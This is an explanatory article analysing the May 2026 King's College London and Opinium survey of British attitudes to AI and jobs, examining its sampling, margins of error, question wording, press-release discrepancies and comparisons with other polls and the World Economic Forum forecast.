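# The King's College London survey on AI, jobs and civil unrest (May 2026)

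## How the survey was done and what it asked

In April 2026 the polling company Opinium, working for King's College London, asked people in the United Kingdom what they expected artificial intelligence (AI) to do to jobs. Of 2,000 members of the public, 69% were worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI. Choosing between two statements, 57% picked the statement that AI will destroy far more jobs than it creates and cause widespread unemployment. On another question, 22% picked the statement that AI will eliminate jobs so fast that civil unrest follows. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), published on 19 May, gives the full results in 93 slides.

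The university's Policy Institute, directed by Bobby Duffy, and its King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, co-directed by the computer scientist Elena Simperl, surveyed the public and employers about their expectations for AI and jobs. They launched the findings at the King's AI Summit: Workforce Futures on 19–20 May, with a press release, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). The summit brought together people from government, business, unions and universities to discuss the same subject. The survey also fits the university's wider programme, whose web page, King's College London's *AI and Workforce Futures*, lists a continuously updated body of evidence on how AI changes work as one of its aims. The same page calls for urgent, coordinated action on education and training. The university had therefore taken a position on policy,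 which is a reason to read the survey's questions closely as well as the headlines.

### The four samples

Opinium carried out four separate studies, and most of the comparisons in the results are comparisons between them.

| Sample | Size | Area | Dates in April 2026 | How Opinium made it representative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 2,000 people aged 16 and over | UK | 16–22 | Weighting by age, gender, ethnicity, region, education and work status; by vote in 2024 and in the EU referendum; by attention to politics |
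| Young people | 1,002 people aged 16–29 | Great Britain | 16–27 | Weighting by age, gender, ethnicity, region, education and work status |
| University students | 1,000 | Great Britain | 16–29 | Weighting by age, gender and level of course |
| Employers | 506 senior decision-makers in businesses with 11 or more staff | UK | 20–29 | A spread of business sizes, sectors and regions; no weighting described |

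A pollster weights a sample by counting some respondents more than others, so that its proportions match those of the population. If the sample has too few young men, the pollster counts each young man as slightly more than one person and each member of an over-represented group as slightly less.

Great Britain excludes Northern Ireland, which has about 3% of the UK's people, so the difference in area hardly affects the comparisons. The overlap between workers and the general public matters more. The "workers" in the results are the 1,215 people in the general public sample who had a job, not a fifth sample, so comparing workers with the public compares them with a group that includes them.

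The employer results need the most careful interpretation. The sample has 110 small organisations (11–49 staff), 204 medium ones, 103 large ones and 89 with a thousand staff or more. Small firms are the great majority of British businesses above ten staff, but only 22% of this sample. A percentage for "all employers" therefore describes managers in this mix of organisations, not the typical firm. One person answered for each business and reported their own seniority.

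Opinium asked every group the three headline questions in the same words, but it worded other questions differently for different groups. For example, it asked the public about entry-level jobs across the whole economy and employers about those in their own organisation, so a gap between their answers may come from the question as much as from a difference in outlook.

### How Opinium finds its respondents

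King's College London did not state in the slides or the press release how the interviews took place, although it should have. Opinium belongs to the British Polling Council, an association of polling companies whose *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* requires every published report of a member's poll to include the interview method.

The respondents most likely came from an online panel, a standing pool of people who have agreed to take surveys. Opinium invites the public to sign up on its website and gives them rewards for taking part, as its *Panellist Portal* explains. An older recruitment page listed over 40,000 members. New members of such a panel usually provide detailed information about themselves, which the company uses to pick a balanced set of people for each survey. Opinium has used similar traits to do this before. For the British half of *Baseline Polling* (2023), a survey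 on an unrelated subject, it matched respondents on age, gender, education, region, work status, past vote and political attention, using targets from the British Election Study, a long-running academic survey of voters.

This method is much better than an open website poll, because the company decides whom to invite, but people still choose to join the pool. The research organisation NatCen argues that balancing a sample by age, sex and region can leave other biases untouched. NatCen sells access to a panel that it recruits at random, so it has a commercial interest in saying so, but the point is fair here. If people who take online surveys for rewards are more comfortable with technology than others of the same age, education and politics, none of the weights in the table would correct for that, and the survey would understate how many people avoid AI.

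The survey's full data tables do not seem to be public. King's College London mentions "computer tables" in a note on rounding but gives no link. Under the Polling Council's rules, a member must put such tables on its website within two working days or supply them on request. They list every question in the order respondents saw it, and the number of people in each group before and after weighting. Opinium commits on its *About us* page to publishing such details on request. Without the tables, outsiders can't tell whether the question about unrest came after a series of questions about job losses.

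### Margin of error

A sample can differ from the population by luck alone. The margin of error is the range within which that luck would usually move a percentage, where "usually" means in 19 samples out of 20. For a random sample the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the percentage written as a fraction and n is the number of people. The margin is widest when p is one half, so pollsters generally quote that figure.

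- For the general public (2,000 people) it is about ±2 points.
- For the young people or the students (about 1,000 each) it is about ±3 points.
- For the employers (506) it is ±4.4 points.
- For the 101 employers who said AI had led them to cut jobs or hiring, and who then answered a question about the effects, it is about ±10 points.

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. *Polls, Damn Polls and Statistics*, by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, notes that a pollster would need 9,604 people for a margin of ±1 point.

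A difference between two groups has a wider margin of error than either group's figure alone, because chance can push the two figures in opposite directions. For two samples of 1,000, each with a margin of about ±3 points, the margin on the difference is ±4.4 points, according to an LSE blog post. This combined margin is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. In the survey, 34% of students expected unrest, compared with 22% of the public. The margins on those figures are about 2.9 and 1.8 points, which combine to 3.4, so chance is unlikely to explain the 12-point gap. The one-point gap between the shares of young people (56%) and the public (57%) who think AI will destroy far more jobs than it creates is small enough to be chance.

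These calculations are exact only for random samples, in which everyone in the population has an equal chance of selection, and a weighted panel is not a random sample. The British Polling Council's *FAQs About Polling* says that samples built to match the population have historically tended to show errors of about the same size. But the Council's standard warning, based on the record of election polls, gives a party's true support a 90% chance of lying within 4 points of a poll's estimate. For random samples of 1,000 to 2,000 people, chance alone would make that margin roughly 2 to 2.5 points. Some of the extra error is specific to elections, where pollsters must also guess who will vote. Election polls can at least be checked against the result, but there is no equivalent check on how many Britons were really worried about AI in April 2026.

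Weighting also widens the margin of error, because a few heavily weighted respondents can account for much of a result. The tables needed to work out how much it does so here are missing. The three headline findings would hold even if each figure moved by 4 points in either direction: most people would still be worried, a majority would still expect far more jobs to be lost than created, and roughly a fifth would still expect unrest. Findings for small subgroups are less secure.

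### Scales, forced choices and don't-knows

Respondents were asked whether they were very worried, somewhat worried, not very worried or not at all worried. The 69% figure combines the 28% who were very worried and the 41% who were somewhat worried. King's College London added rounded percentages throughout, and warns that exact totals may differ by a point or two.

The other two headlines come from forced-choice questions, in which respondents pick whichever of two or three statements is closest to their view. On jobs, the choice was between "AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates, leading to widespread unemployment" and a statement that AI will create at least as many jobs as it eliminates. This format makes people weigh one outcome against another, whereas a scale lets them agree with everything that sounds reasonable. But it also limits them to the outcomes on offer, so someone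 who expects AI to destroy somewhat more jobs than it creates, without mass unemployment, must pick the nearer statement or say "don't know". The pessimistic statement also makes two claims at once. The British Polling Council's *A Quick Guide for Journalists* (2023) warns against such double-barrelled questions because nobody can tell which half people were responding to.

For the question about unrest, respondents chose which of three statements came closest to their view: AI eliminates jobs so fast that it causes civil unrest, AI eliminates jobs but not that fast, or new jobs arrive quickly enough for society to adapt. They gave no probabilities, so choosing the first statement expresses a weaker view than predicting a riot.

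The share of the public who answered "don't know" was 11% on worry, 26% on job creation and 31% on unrest. Excluding these respondents raises the reported figure for worry from 69% to 78% (69 ÷ 89), for job creation from 57% to 77% (57 ÷ 74) and for unrest from 22% to 32% (22 ÷ 69). The 12-point gap between the reported figures for worry and job creation therefore comes almost entirely from people who had no view on job creation.

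The reported 22% is a share of all members of the public surveyed, and the 32% is a share of those who gave an opinion. Neither is the right way to count, and it is unknown how the rest would answer if pressed. The choice matters when groups differ in how readily they answer. Only 10% of students said "don't know" about unrest, so leaving them out raises the student figure from 34% to just 38%. The gap between students and the public then shrinks from 12 points to about 6, which is still a little more than chance would usually produce. About half of the original gap comes from students being more willing to give an opinion.

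According to the Polling Council's guide, if many people answer "don't know", the pollster probably should not have asked the question. That seems too harsh for a survey that King's plans to repeat, because a fall in the share of don't-knows would itself be worth reporting. In her June talk, *More fear than hope*, Simperl (2026) said that many people were still making up their minds about AI.

### One wave, so far

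King's calls the survey the first wave of a tracker, which repeats the same questions over time to measure change. One wave cannot show whether worry is rising or falling, and no second wave seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

Of the public, 32% think AI is mainly replacing workers today, and 47% think it will mainly be doing so in five years' time. Both answers date from the same week in April, so the gap between them shows the change people expect. It doesn't show whether their expectations have become gloomier over the past year.

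When a second wave does come, with 2,000 people in each wave, a figure near 50% would have to move by more than 3 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The threshold would be between 4 and 5 points for students and about 6 for employers. Results from other pollsters cannot replace a second wave, because only repeating the same question in a comparable sample can establish a change. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, from September 2026, uses YouGov's own questions.

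### Where the press release and the slides differ

Most of the differences between the press release and the slides are small. The press release gives both 63% and 64% for the share of employers worried about job losses, while the slides give 63%. For the share of employers who expect AI to create at least as many jobs as it eliminates, the press release gives 48% and the slides give 49%. The opening lines of the press release describe the public as worried about "the economic impacts of AI", but Opinium asked about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI. That question is narrower, because a person can worry about job losses and still expect AI to make the country richer.

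The press release uses figures from the wrong question on vocational careers. According to the release, 49% of the public and 67% of employers say young people should put vocational and technical careers ahead of university, as better protection from AI. Those are the shares who agreed with a weaker statement, that alternatives to university such as apprenticeships "may be more effective" in preparing young people for work shaped by AI. Opinium did ask a forced-choice question about putting vocational careers ahead of university. In the slides, 54% of the public and 52% of employers chose vocational careers, while 19% and 39% chose university and graduate careers.

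Because of the slip, the press release makes employers look 18 points keener on vocational routes than the public. On the question about career advice, the two groups are level, within the margin of error. Among employers, 67% agreed that the alternatives may be more effective and 59% agreed that university is still the best route to a successful career, so at least a quarter must have agreed with both.

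## Worry about the economy and worry about one's own job

### What seven in ten people were worried about

Opinium asked every group how worried they were, if at all, about "the economic impact of job losses caused by AI". At first sight, the groups' answers barely differ.

| Group | Very worried | Somewhat worried | Not very or not at all worried | Don't know | Worried, leaving out don't-knows |
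|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 28% | 41% | 20% | 11% | 78% |
| Young people | 28% | 41% | 22% | 8% | 75% |
| University students | 30% | 38% | 27% | 4% | 71% |
| Workers | 28% | 41% | 23% | 8% | 75% |
| Employers | 22% | 41% | 34% | 3% | 65% |

King's College London's announcement *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* slightly overstates the similarity when it describes the concern as "just as strong" among employers as among workers. The six-point gap between the two groups is a little larger than chance would usually produce, and a third of employers were not worried, compared with under a quarter of workers. Some of the similarity is also due to "don't know" answers. Among people who gave an opinion, the share who were worried ranges from 65% of employers to 78% of the public.

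The question's wording matters more than these differences, because it presupposes that AI will cause job losses and lets respondents say only how they feel about the consequences. Someone who expects few losses could not say so, and might reasonably answer "somewhat worried" because large losses would be bad if they came. Many employers probably fall into this group. Among employers, 63% were worried but only 37% chose the statement that AI will cause widespread unemployment, so at least a quarter were worried without choosing it. Since 69% of employers were also excited about new job opportunities from AI, at least three in ten were both worried and excited.

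A question without that premise produced a much lower figure than 69%. In a poll of more than 3,700 adults for the Tony Blair Institute, 38% saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% as an opportunity (Milmo, 2025, *Many Britons view AI as risk to economy, says Tony Blair thinktank*). Pessimists outnumbered optimists there too, by almost two to one. The polls were seven months apart and the formats differed, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from the premise.

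The 28% who were "very worried" are a better guide to how strongly people feel than the 69% who were worried overall, because most of the worried chose the milder answer.

### Workers worry less about their own jobs

Opinium also asked workers, on the same scale, about "your own job being replaced by AI". Only 38% were worried (16% very and 22% somewhat), 31 points fewer than were worried about the economy, and 55% were not. The same 1,215 people answered both questions, so at least 31% of workers must be worried about the economy but not about their own job. One of the introductory slides makes the gap look smaller by putting worry about general job losses at "six in 10", when the figure is 69%.

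Graduates were more likely than non-graduates to be worried about their own jobs (45% to 34%). King's College London counts anyone with a higher education qualification at Level 4 or above as a graduate, which includes some qualifications below a full degree. The 11-point difference is about twice the margin of error for comparing the two groups. Among graduates, 19% were very worried.

The gap was smaller among employers, of whom 45% were worried about AI replacing jobs in their own organisation, 18 points fewer than were worried about AI's economic impact.

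The pattern is at least three years old. In May 2023, after reports that the telecoms company BT would cut up to 55,000 jobs, YouGov's *Six in ten expect more jobs will be lost to robotics* found that 62% of workers expected robotics and AI to destroy more jobs than they created. Yet 59% thought humans would still mainly be doing jobs like their own in 30 years, and only 25% thought machines would. In 2024, *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs*, from the Washington-based technology policy think tank ITIF, reported that 66% of UK adults expected AI to contribute to unemployment.

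### Why the two answers differ

The two answers are compatible. Suppose AI eliminated one job in ten. The nine workers in ten who kept their jobs would have been right not to worry about losing them, but also right to worry about the economy, because people who lose their wages spend less and pay less tax, and employers with plenty of applicants have less reason to raise pay.

The answers fit this explanation well. Workers make up about three-fifths of the general public sample, and 69% of both groups are worried, so the people in the sample without a job must be about as worried as those with one. Many of those without a job are retired, so their worry must be about something else, such as the state of the country or the prospects of people they know. A question about a parent's own job also doesn't measure worry about their children. Half of the parents with children under 30 were worried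 about how AI might affect their child's career, and 15% were excited.

A normal recession hurts even many people who keep their jobs. Half of workers thought that if AI caused widespread job losses, the result would be worse than a normal recession, because AI would keep improving and taking jobs before workers could recover. Another 15% thought it would be like a normal recession, and 12% expected something better, with new opportunities appearing at the same time.

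People may also simply think themselves safer than others. The survey found a similar gap on another question. Opinium split the public sample in two and asked one half whether AI tools are making "people's ability to think for themselves" better or worse, and the other half about their own ability. In the first half, 60% said worse, compared with 27% in the second. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could adjust one answer to match the other. Part of the gap arises because the version about oneself included the answer "I don't use AI tools", which 18% chose. Excluding them raises the 27% to 33% (27 ÷ 82), which is still far below 60%.

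This is decent evidence that people see a harm in others that they don't see in themselves, but it applies only partly to jobs. The two questions about thinking concern the same harm, whereas damage to the economy and losing one's own job are different harms. It is also hard to notice one's own thinking getting worse, while most people know what their job consists of.

That knowledge could explain some of the gap, if people see the obstacles to automating their own jobs but fear for jobs they know less well. Opinium asked workers how much of their daily work AI can already do at least as well as they can. Just under half (48%) said very little or none, and 40% said at least some. Graduates were more likely than non-graduates to say at least some (49%, compared with 33%), a difference close to the one in their worry. Graduates were also more excited about AI making their own job easier or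 more interesting (41%, compared with 28%). So graduates seem to expect AI to affect their work more, for good and ill, and their greater worry doesn't look like general gloom about AI.

Workers do not seem to think other people's jobs are much more exposed to AI than their own, which counts against a large bias. A job is exposed to the extent that AI could perform or enhance its tasks, whether or not anyone loses the job as a result. When Opinium asked what share of UK workers are in occupations with such tasks, the median guess among workers was 40%, the same as the share who said AI can do at least some of their own work. The comparison is loose, because tasks AI could enhance are a broader category than work it can do now. But the International Monetary Fund's estimate is about 70%, and a guess so far below that would be surprising if workers were exaggerating the threat to everyone else.

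Age must play some part too. Among workers aged 16–29, 44% thought it likely that AI would force them to retrain for another career at some point in their lives, compared with 36% of those aged 30–44 and 16% of those aged 45–64. A 62-year-old can be calm about their own job because they expect to leave it soon, and still fear for the economy.

To measure any bias, King's would have to ask workers to estimate both the chance that AI will take their own job and the share of all jobs it will take. If a representative sample of workers expected AI to take 20% of jobs over a given period, but put their own chances of losing their job to it over that period at 10% on average, they could not all be right. Answers about how worried people are can't be checked this way. For now, the simplest reading is that most of these workers hold two compatible opinions, perhaps with some misplaced confidence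 about their own jobs.

### General attitudes, and the gap between men and women

Opinium also asked the public how far they agreed with seven general statements about AI. The answers leaned negative, and between a quarter and a third of people took neither side on each statement.

- Nearly half (48%) would rather avoid technologies based on AI.
- The share who are afraid of AI is 41%, and the same share think it has more disadvantages than advantages.
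- Only 24% think AI is positive for humanity, and 39% disagree.
- On whether AI is positive for the UK, 28% agree and 32% disagree.
- On whether AI will improve their own life, 27% agree and 38% disagree.
- Even so, 43% say they will use AI in the future and 26% say they won't.

Women are more negative than men on all three statements about benefits for which the slides compare the sexes.

| Statement | Women: agree | Women: disagree | Men: agree | Men: disagree |
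|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is positive for humanity | 18% | 44% | 30% | 35% |
| AI is positive for the UK | 23% | 34% | 33% | 29% |
| AI will improve my life | 22% | 41% | 32% | 34% |

Among parents of children under 30, 56% of mothers and 43% of fathers were worried about AI's effect on their child's career, while 9% of mothers and 22% of fathers were excited about it. The difference between the sexes also appears among university students, although they are more positive overall.

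These answers do not show whether women are more worried about job losses, and the slide on job losses has no breakdown by gender. Official figures suggest they may not be. In June 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) gave 3,510 adults in Great Britain a list of ways in which AI could harm their lives, including putting their job at risk. Men and women were equally likely to be concerned about each one. However, men were more likely to think AI could raise their income (10%, compared with 4% of women) or improve their job prospects (11% and 7%), and to agree that AI would benefit them (41% and 31%). ONS (2025), which reports an earlier round from August 2025, found the same ten-point gap on that last question.

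Women seem to expect fewer benefits from AI than men do, and about as many harms. This is probably not because their jobs are more exposed to AI. In the King's survey, 39% of female workers and 41% of male workers said that AI can already do at least some of their work as well as they can.

### What other British polls asked

The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, published a higher figure for worry about one's own job nine months before the King's survey. In July 2025 the polling company Survation asked 2,605 UK adults from an online panel about the impact of AI and new technologies on their job, and 51% were concerned. The figure was 62% among workers aged 25–34. Concern hardly varied by party, at 52% among Labour voters, 49% among Conservative voters and 52% among Reform UK voters.

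The difference between 51% and 38% does not show that personal worry fell between the two surveys. An impact on someone's job can mean a worse contract or closer monitoring as well as redundancy, and the TUC reports that people most often mentioned job losses or changes to their terms and conditions. "New technologies" also covers more than AI. The TUC had an interest in a high number because it released the figure alongside its own plan for AI in the workplace, but the wording alone could easily account for the difference.

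The ONS survey of June 2026 is a useful check on the online panels because it does not rely on volunteers. The ONS draws a random sample from people who have already completed one of its other household surveys, and 40% of those it approached in June took part. In *Public concern over employment and AI is rising*, Aman Navani of the Work Foundation, a research group at Lancaster University, summarised the result as one in three adults thinking that AI could put their job at risk. That average includes retired people. The share was 47% at ages 16–29, 49% at ages 30–49, 24% at ages 50–69 and 4% at ages 70 and over.

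The ONS figure for people under 50 is higher than the 38% of workers in the King's survey, but the ONS question was easier to agree with. People can say something "could" happen to them without being worried about it, and a job can be at risk without AI replacing it completely. Together, these polls suggest that between a third and a half of working-age people see some threat to their own job, depending on the question.

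People also fear some other effects of AI on their own lives more than its effect on jobs. In the ONS survey, 81% thought AI could make it difficult to tell whether news or information is fake, 77% that it could use their personal data without consent, and 63% that it could expose them to more cybercrime. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, from October 2026, also identifies privacy and trust as the main concerns, and reports that half of Britons still use AI every week.

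Large shares of people tend to say they are concerned when a survey question names a single bad outcome. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity, a larger share than were worried about job losses in the King's survey four months later. This probably doesn't mean that the British public thinks about human extinction more than about work, which is a reason not to rank fears by comparing percentages from separate questions.

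British Social Attitudes, NatCen's long-running survey, would be a good comparison because it doesn't depend on volunteers either, but its recent work on AI covers other topics. NatCen's September 2026 podcast episode *Attitudes to... AI* discusses public opinion on AI in healthcare, welfare, surveillance and policing, and its description does not mention jobs.

### Whether worry is rising

Our World in Data points out that long-run comparable data on opinions about AI is rare, but three organisations have some for Britain. The ONS has asked about the benefits and risks of AI since November 2023. *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports on a King's College London project, separate from the jobs survey, that repeated a question about risks and benefits from 2023. The polling company Deltapoll interviewed 2,055 UK adults for that project. The research company Ipsos (2026) has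 asked Britons since 1997 whether they fear that technological progress is destroying our lives.

| Source | Answer | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | Disagree that AI will benefit them | 14% (November 2023), 20% (August 2025) | 27% (June 2026) |
| ONS | AI has more risks than benefits | 26% (November 2023), 25% (August 2024) | 38% (June 2026) |
| King's College London | AI has more risks than benefits | 48% (October 2023) | 52% (June 2026) |
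| Ipsos | Fear that technological progress is destroying our lives | 55% (2025) | 62% (2026) |
| Ipsos | Disagree that AI is having a positive impact on the world | 41% (2025) | 49% (2026) |

All five figures have risen. The best evidence is the ONS increase from 20% to 27% in under a year, which is far more than chance would usually produce in samples of over 3,000. The ONS shows people a short definition of AI before asking, and it used the same definition on both dates. Between 2023 and 2025 it added self-driving vehicles to the examples in that definition, so the longer comparisons are a little less reliable.

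Much of the change came from people who previously had no firm opinion. The share who neither agreed nor disagreed that AI would benefit them fell from 47% in 2023 to 37% in 2026, while the share who agreed hardly changed, from 38% to 36%. The share who answered "don't know" when asked about AI's risks and benefits fell from 12% to 5%. Excluding these answers reduces the rise in "more risks than benefits" since 2023 only slightly, from 12 points to about 10.

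The Deltapoll rise is much smaller, and only just larger than chance would usually produce if the 2023 sample was of similar size. It also starts from a much higher level. The likely reason is that the ONS lets people answer that risks and benefits are equal, which 43% did, while 86% of Deltapoll's respondents chose one or the other. People who moved from a neutral to a negative view would show up clearly in the ONS figures, but many of them may have already counted as negative in Deltapoll's.

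YouGov likewise reported in September 2026 that Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI. The article followed a week of prominent warnings about AI's risks, so some of the worry may have been temporary.

The table has no series on jobs, but the ONS asks people to name the important issues facing the country. The share who chose employment rose from 31% in June 2024 to 41% a year later and 54% in June 2026. Navani suggests that AI is adding to fears about the job market. That is plausible, but the question doesn't mention AI, and he also points to redundancies, a slowing labour market and stagnating wages, any of which could have raised the figure without AI. The general rise in negative views of AI, however, is well established.

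Results on workers' worry about their own jobs from a second wave of the King's survey could be compared with YouGov's tracker *How much Brits worry about the automation of their work*. Twice a year, YouGov asks around a thousand British workers how worried they are that their type of work could be automated within their lifetime. The King's question is worded similarly, but it has no time limit and specifically mentions replacement by AI.

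Between 2024 and 2026, Americans became more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs, while their general concern about AI hardly changed. A trend in general attitudes is therefore a poor substitute for a trend in worry about jobs. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was still 52% in 2026. The share who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, and from 61% to 73% among adults under 30.

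## Whether AI will destroy more jobs than it creates

When Opinium asked people to choose between two statements about jobs, 57% of the public chose the one saying that AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates and cause widespread unemployment. Most groups answered similarly. Only employers preferred the other statement, that AI will create at least as many jobs as it eliminates.

| Group | Far more jobs eliminated | As many or more created | Don't know |
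|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 57% | 17% | 26% |
| Young people | 56% | 22% | 22% |
| University students | 55% | 33% | 12% |
| Workers | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Employers | 37% | 49% | 14% |

Leaving out the "don't know" answers raises the pessimistic share to 77% of the public but only 43% of employers (37 ÷ 86), so the gap grows from 20 points to 34. Employers probably know more than most people about how firms plan to use AI. But they also decide whether to buy it, and few would like to think they are causing mass unemployment. Better information may therefore explain only part of their optimism.

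King's College London opened its press release by reporting that six in ten think AI "will eliminate more jobs than it creates". That is a milder belief than the one 57% chose, which included the word "far" and a prediction of unemployment. If AI eliminated 500,000 British jobs over ten years and created 400,000, the net loss of 100,000 would hardly show in a country with about 34 million people in work.

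### The same belief in other words

Opinium also asked whether new jobs and opportunities created by AI will "make up for the jobs that are lost". Among the public, 28% agreed, 48% disagreed and 24% didn't know. The 57% who chose the statement about widespread unemployment expected AI to eliminate far more jobs than it creates, so they should all have disagreed. At least 9% of the public therefore chose that statement but either agreed that new jobs would make up for the losses or didn't know.

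Some students gave contradictory answers. Of all the students, 55% expected widespread unemployment and 51% agreed that new jobs would make up for the losses. Those shares add up to 106%, so at least 6% of students must have said both, give or take a point or two for rounding. The real overlap could be much larger.

The overlap is wider among employers on another pair of questions. Two-thirds (66%) agreed that new jobs would make up for the losses, but 51% chose the statement that companies will spend their savings from AI on more AI, "leading to further job losses". At least 17% must therefore have given both answers. Another 38% chose the alternative, that companies will use the savings to hire people in new roles. The public was more pessimistic about the savings, with 59% choosing more spending on AI and 15% choosing new hiring.

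People can hold both beliefs without contradicting themselves. AI might cause ten years of high unemployment before new jobs catch up, or the new jobs might come from companies that don't exist yet. But the wording of the questions is a more likely explanation for much of the overlap. Some people tend to agree with whatever claim they see, which survey researchers call acquiescence, and a forced choice reduces this effect. The hopeful statement also mentioned "opportunities" as well as jobs, which makes it easier to agree with. *Is Your Boss an Algorithm?*, published on Ipsos iSay, a website for people who take Ipsos surveys, reports a similar overlap, with 67% fearing job losses and 43% of the same population predicting that AI would create new roles.

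Among the public, pessimistic answers outnumbered hopeful ones under all these wordings, by 57% to 17%, 48% to 28% and 59% to 15%. Students' answers varied with the wording, leaning towards pessimism on the forced choice (55% to 33%) but towards optimism on the agree-or-disagree question (51% to 41%).

Asked about particular jobs, the public was much less gloomy. Opinium listed ten and asked whether AI would replace each one, reduce the number of such jobs, change how people do the work, or have no effect. The shares who expected AI to replace or reduce the job were:

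- 46% for computer programmers, 44% for graphic designers and 30% for journalists
- 20% for company directors and for retail assistants, and 19% for teachers
- 12% for doctors and 10% for truck drivers
- 8% for care workers and for builders

Each person could give only one answer per job, so someone who expected AI both to change teaching and to reduce the number of teachers had to choose. The ten jobs in the survey are also a small part of the economy. Even so, widespread unemployment seems unlikely without heavy losses in common jobs such as shop work, and only a fifth of the public expected losses there. The 57% may reflect a general sense of threat more than a view about which jobs will disappear.

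### Britain and the United States

Opinium took the statement about new jobs making up for losses from an American survey. Ipsos (2026) put it to 1,085 US adults on 27–28 January 2026, and 35% agreed, 53% disagreed and 12% didn't know. Americans were more likely than Britons both to agree and to disagree, because they were half as likely to have no opinion. Among people who gave an opinion, 40% of Americans and 37% of Britons agreed, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

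Ipsos had asked Americans the same question three years earlier. The share who disagreed rose from 42% in early 2023 to 48% that August and 53% in 2026. The share who agreed fell from 38% to 30% and then recovered to 35%, while the share who answered "don't know" fell from 20% to 12%. If the British follow the American pattern, many of the 24% who had no view in April 2026 will become pessimists.

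One of the other American comparisons on the slides is wrong. King's College London says that 52% of the British public, but only 36% of Americans, think AI will lead to *less* transparency and accountability in corporate decisions, and calls the difference "striking". But Ipsos had asked Americans whether AI would lead to *more*. About half of them disagreed, so roughly half of each country gave the pessimistic answer. The comparison on job creation doesn't have this problem, because the statement was the same in both countries.

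In a poll for Google in 21 countries, Ipsos (2026) asked whether AI in the workplace would create new jobs and ultimately help workers, or eliminate jobs and ultimately hurt them. On average, 50% chose each. Google has an interest in good news about AI, and many of the countries may be more optimistic than Britain. But the pessimistic option was also a much weaker claim than the British survey's "far more jobs" and "widespread unemployment", which makes the British result look stronger.

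### The World Economic Forum forecast

Opinium also asked how likely it was that within five years AI would eliminate around 90 million jobs worldwide but create nearly double that number. Among the public, 25% thought this likely, 47% thought it unlikely and 28% didn't know. Students were more inclined to believe it (50% likely, 42% unlikely), and employers were almost evenly split (47% likely, 45% unlikely). King's College London attributes the prediction to the World Economic Forum.

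The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) predicts that 170 million jobs will be created and 92 million displaced by 2030. Those figures cover every major trend the Forum studied, including the green transition, ageing populations, trade restrictions and the rising cost of living, as well as AI. The report's separate figures for AI and related technology are far smaller.

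| Trend | Jobs created | Jobs displaced | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trends together | 170 million | 92 million | +78 million |
| Wider digital access | 19 million | 9 million | +10 million |
| AI and information processing | 11 million | 9 million | +2 million |
| Robots and autonomous systems | not stated | not stated | −5 million |

The survey statement's figure for jobs displaced by AI was therefore ten times the Forum's, and its figure for jobs created was about fifteen times the Forum's. The Forum expects farm work to add the most jobs, 35 million, mainly because of the green transition.

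Even the smaller figures are rough. The World Economic Forum surveyed just over 1,000 large employers in 55 economies in late 2024, asked which jobs they expected to grow or shrink, and scaled up the answers using employment statistics. The calculation covers jobs held by 1.18 billion people, and the Forum warns against treating the results as comprehensive. Its net figures for individual trends add up to less than half of the 78 million, so much of the change seems to be unattributed, and AI's share could be larger than the table suggests. The employers also answered before two years of rapid progress in AI.

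In the press release, Duffy said that only a quarter of the public agree with the Forum that AI will create twice as many jobs as it eliminates. But the Forum had not forecast this, and its AI figures support the 47% who called the statement unlikely. The question also combined two claims, so people could reject it for opposite reasons, because either 90 million losses or 170 million new jobs seemed too high. The 48% who disagreed that new jobs would make up for losses are better evidence of public scepticism.

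### "Worse than a normal recession"

Asked about the economic consequences "if artificial intelligence (AI) leads to widespread job losses", half of the public, like half of workers, said they would be worse than a normal recession. Another 15% expected something similar to a normal recession, 10% expected something better, and 25% didn't know. Employers were more hopeful, with 39% saying worse and 31% saying better.

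The slide's title and the detailed part of the press release both keep the "if", but the release's opening lines drop it. There, King's College London writes that half of the public think AI's impact "will be worse than a normal recession". This is a different claim, because someone who thinks mass job losses from AI are almost impossible can still believe that they would be worse than a normal recession if they happened.

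The published figures don't show how many people both expected widespread unemployment and thought the consequences of widespread job losses would be worse than a recession. Since 57% said the first and 50% said the second, the share who said both could be anywhere from 7% (57 + 50 − 100) to 50%. The same 2,000 people answered both questions, so King's could calculate the exact share from its existing data.

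The answer "worse" included the reason that AI would keep improving, leaving workers no time to recover. Respondents who expected a worse downturn for another reason, such as falling tax revenue, had to accept that explanation or choose a different answer. Economists disagree about whether AI's continued improvement would leave workers no time to recover.

### How economists reason about the net effect

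Most economists who study automation start from the tasks that make up a job. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed this approach, and *Generative AI* (Egan, 2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, uses it to describe four effects of AI on employment.

- **Displacement:** AI takes over some tasks, and firms need fewer people to do them.
- **Productivity:** workers produce more at lower cost. If firms expand as a result, they need more people for the tasks that AI can't do.
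- **New tasks:** technology creates work that didn't exist before. One example is the growing demand for engineers who fit AI tools into a client's way of working.
- **Reallocation:** jobs move from shrinking industries to growing ones, and some workers have to retrain.

The first two effects can cancel out. Suppose a firm's 100 accountants complete 1,000 audits a year, and AI lets each of them do 25% more. The firm could now do the same work with 80 people, but if lower prices attracted enough customers for 1,250 audits, it would still need all 100. Employment equals output divided by output per worker, so the number of jobs falls only if demand grows more slowly than productivity. Demand for audits might hardly grow, because companies don't buy extra audits when they are cheap. Their savings would go to shareholders, staff or other suppliers, and some of that money would pay for jobs elsewhere.

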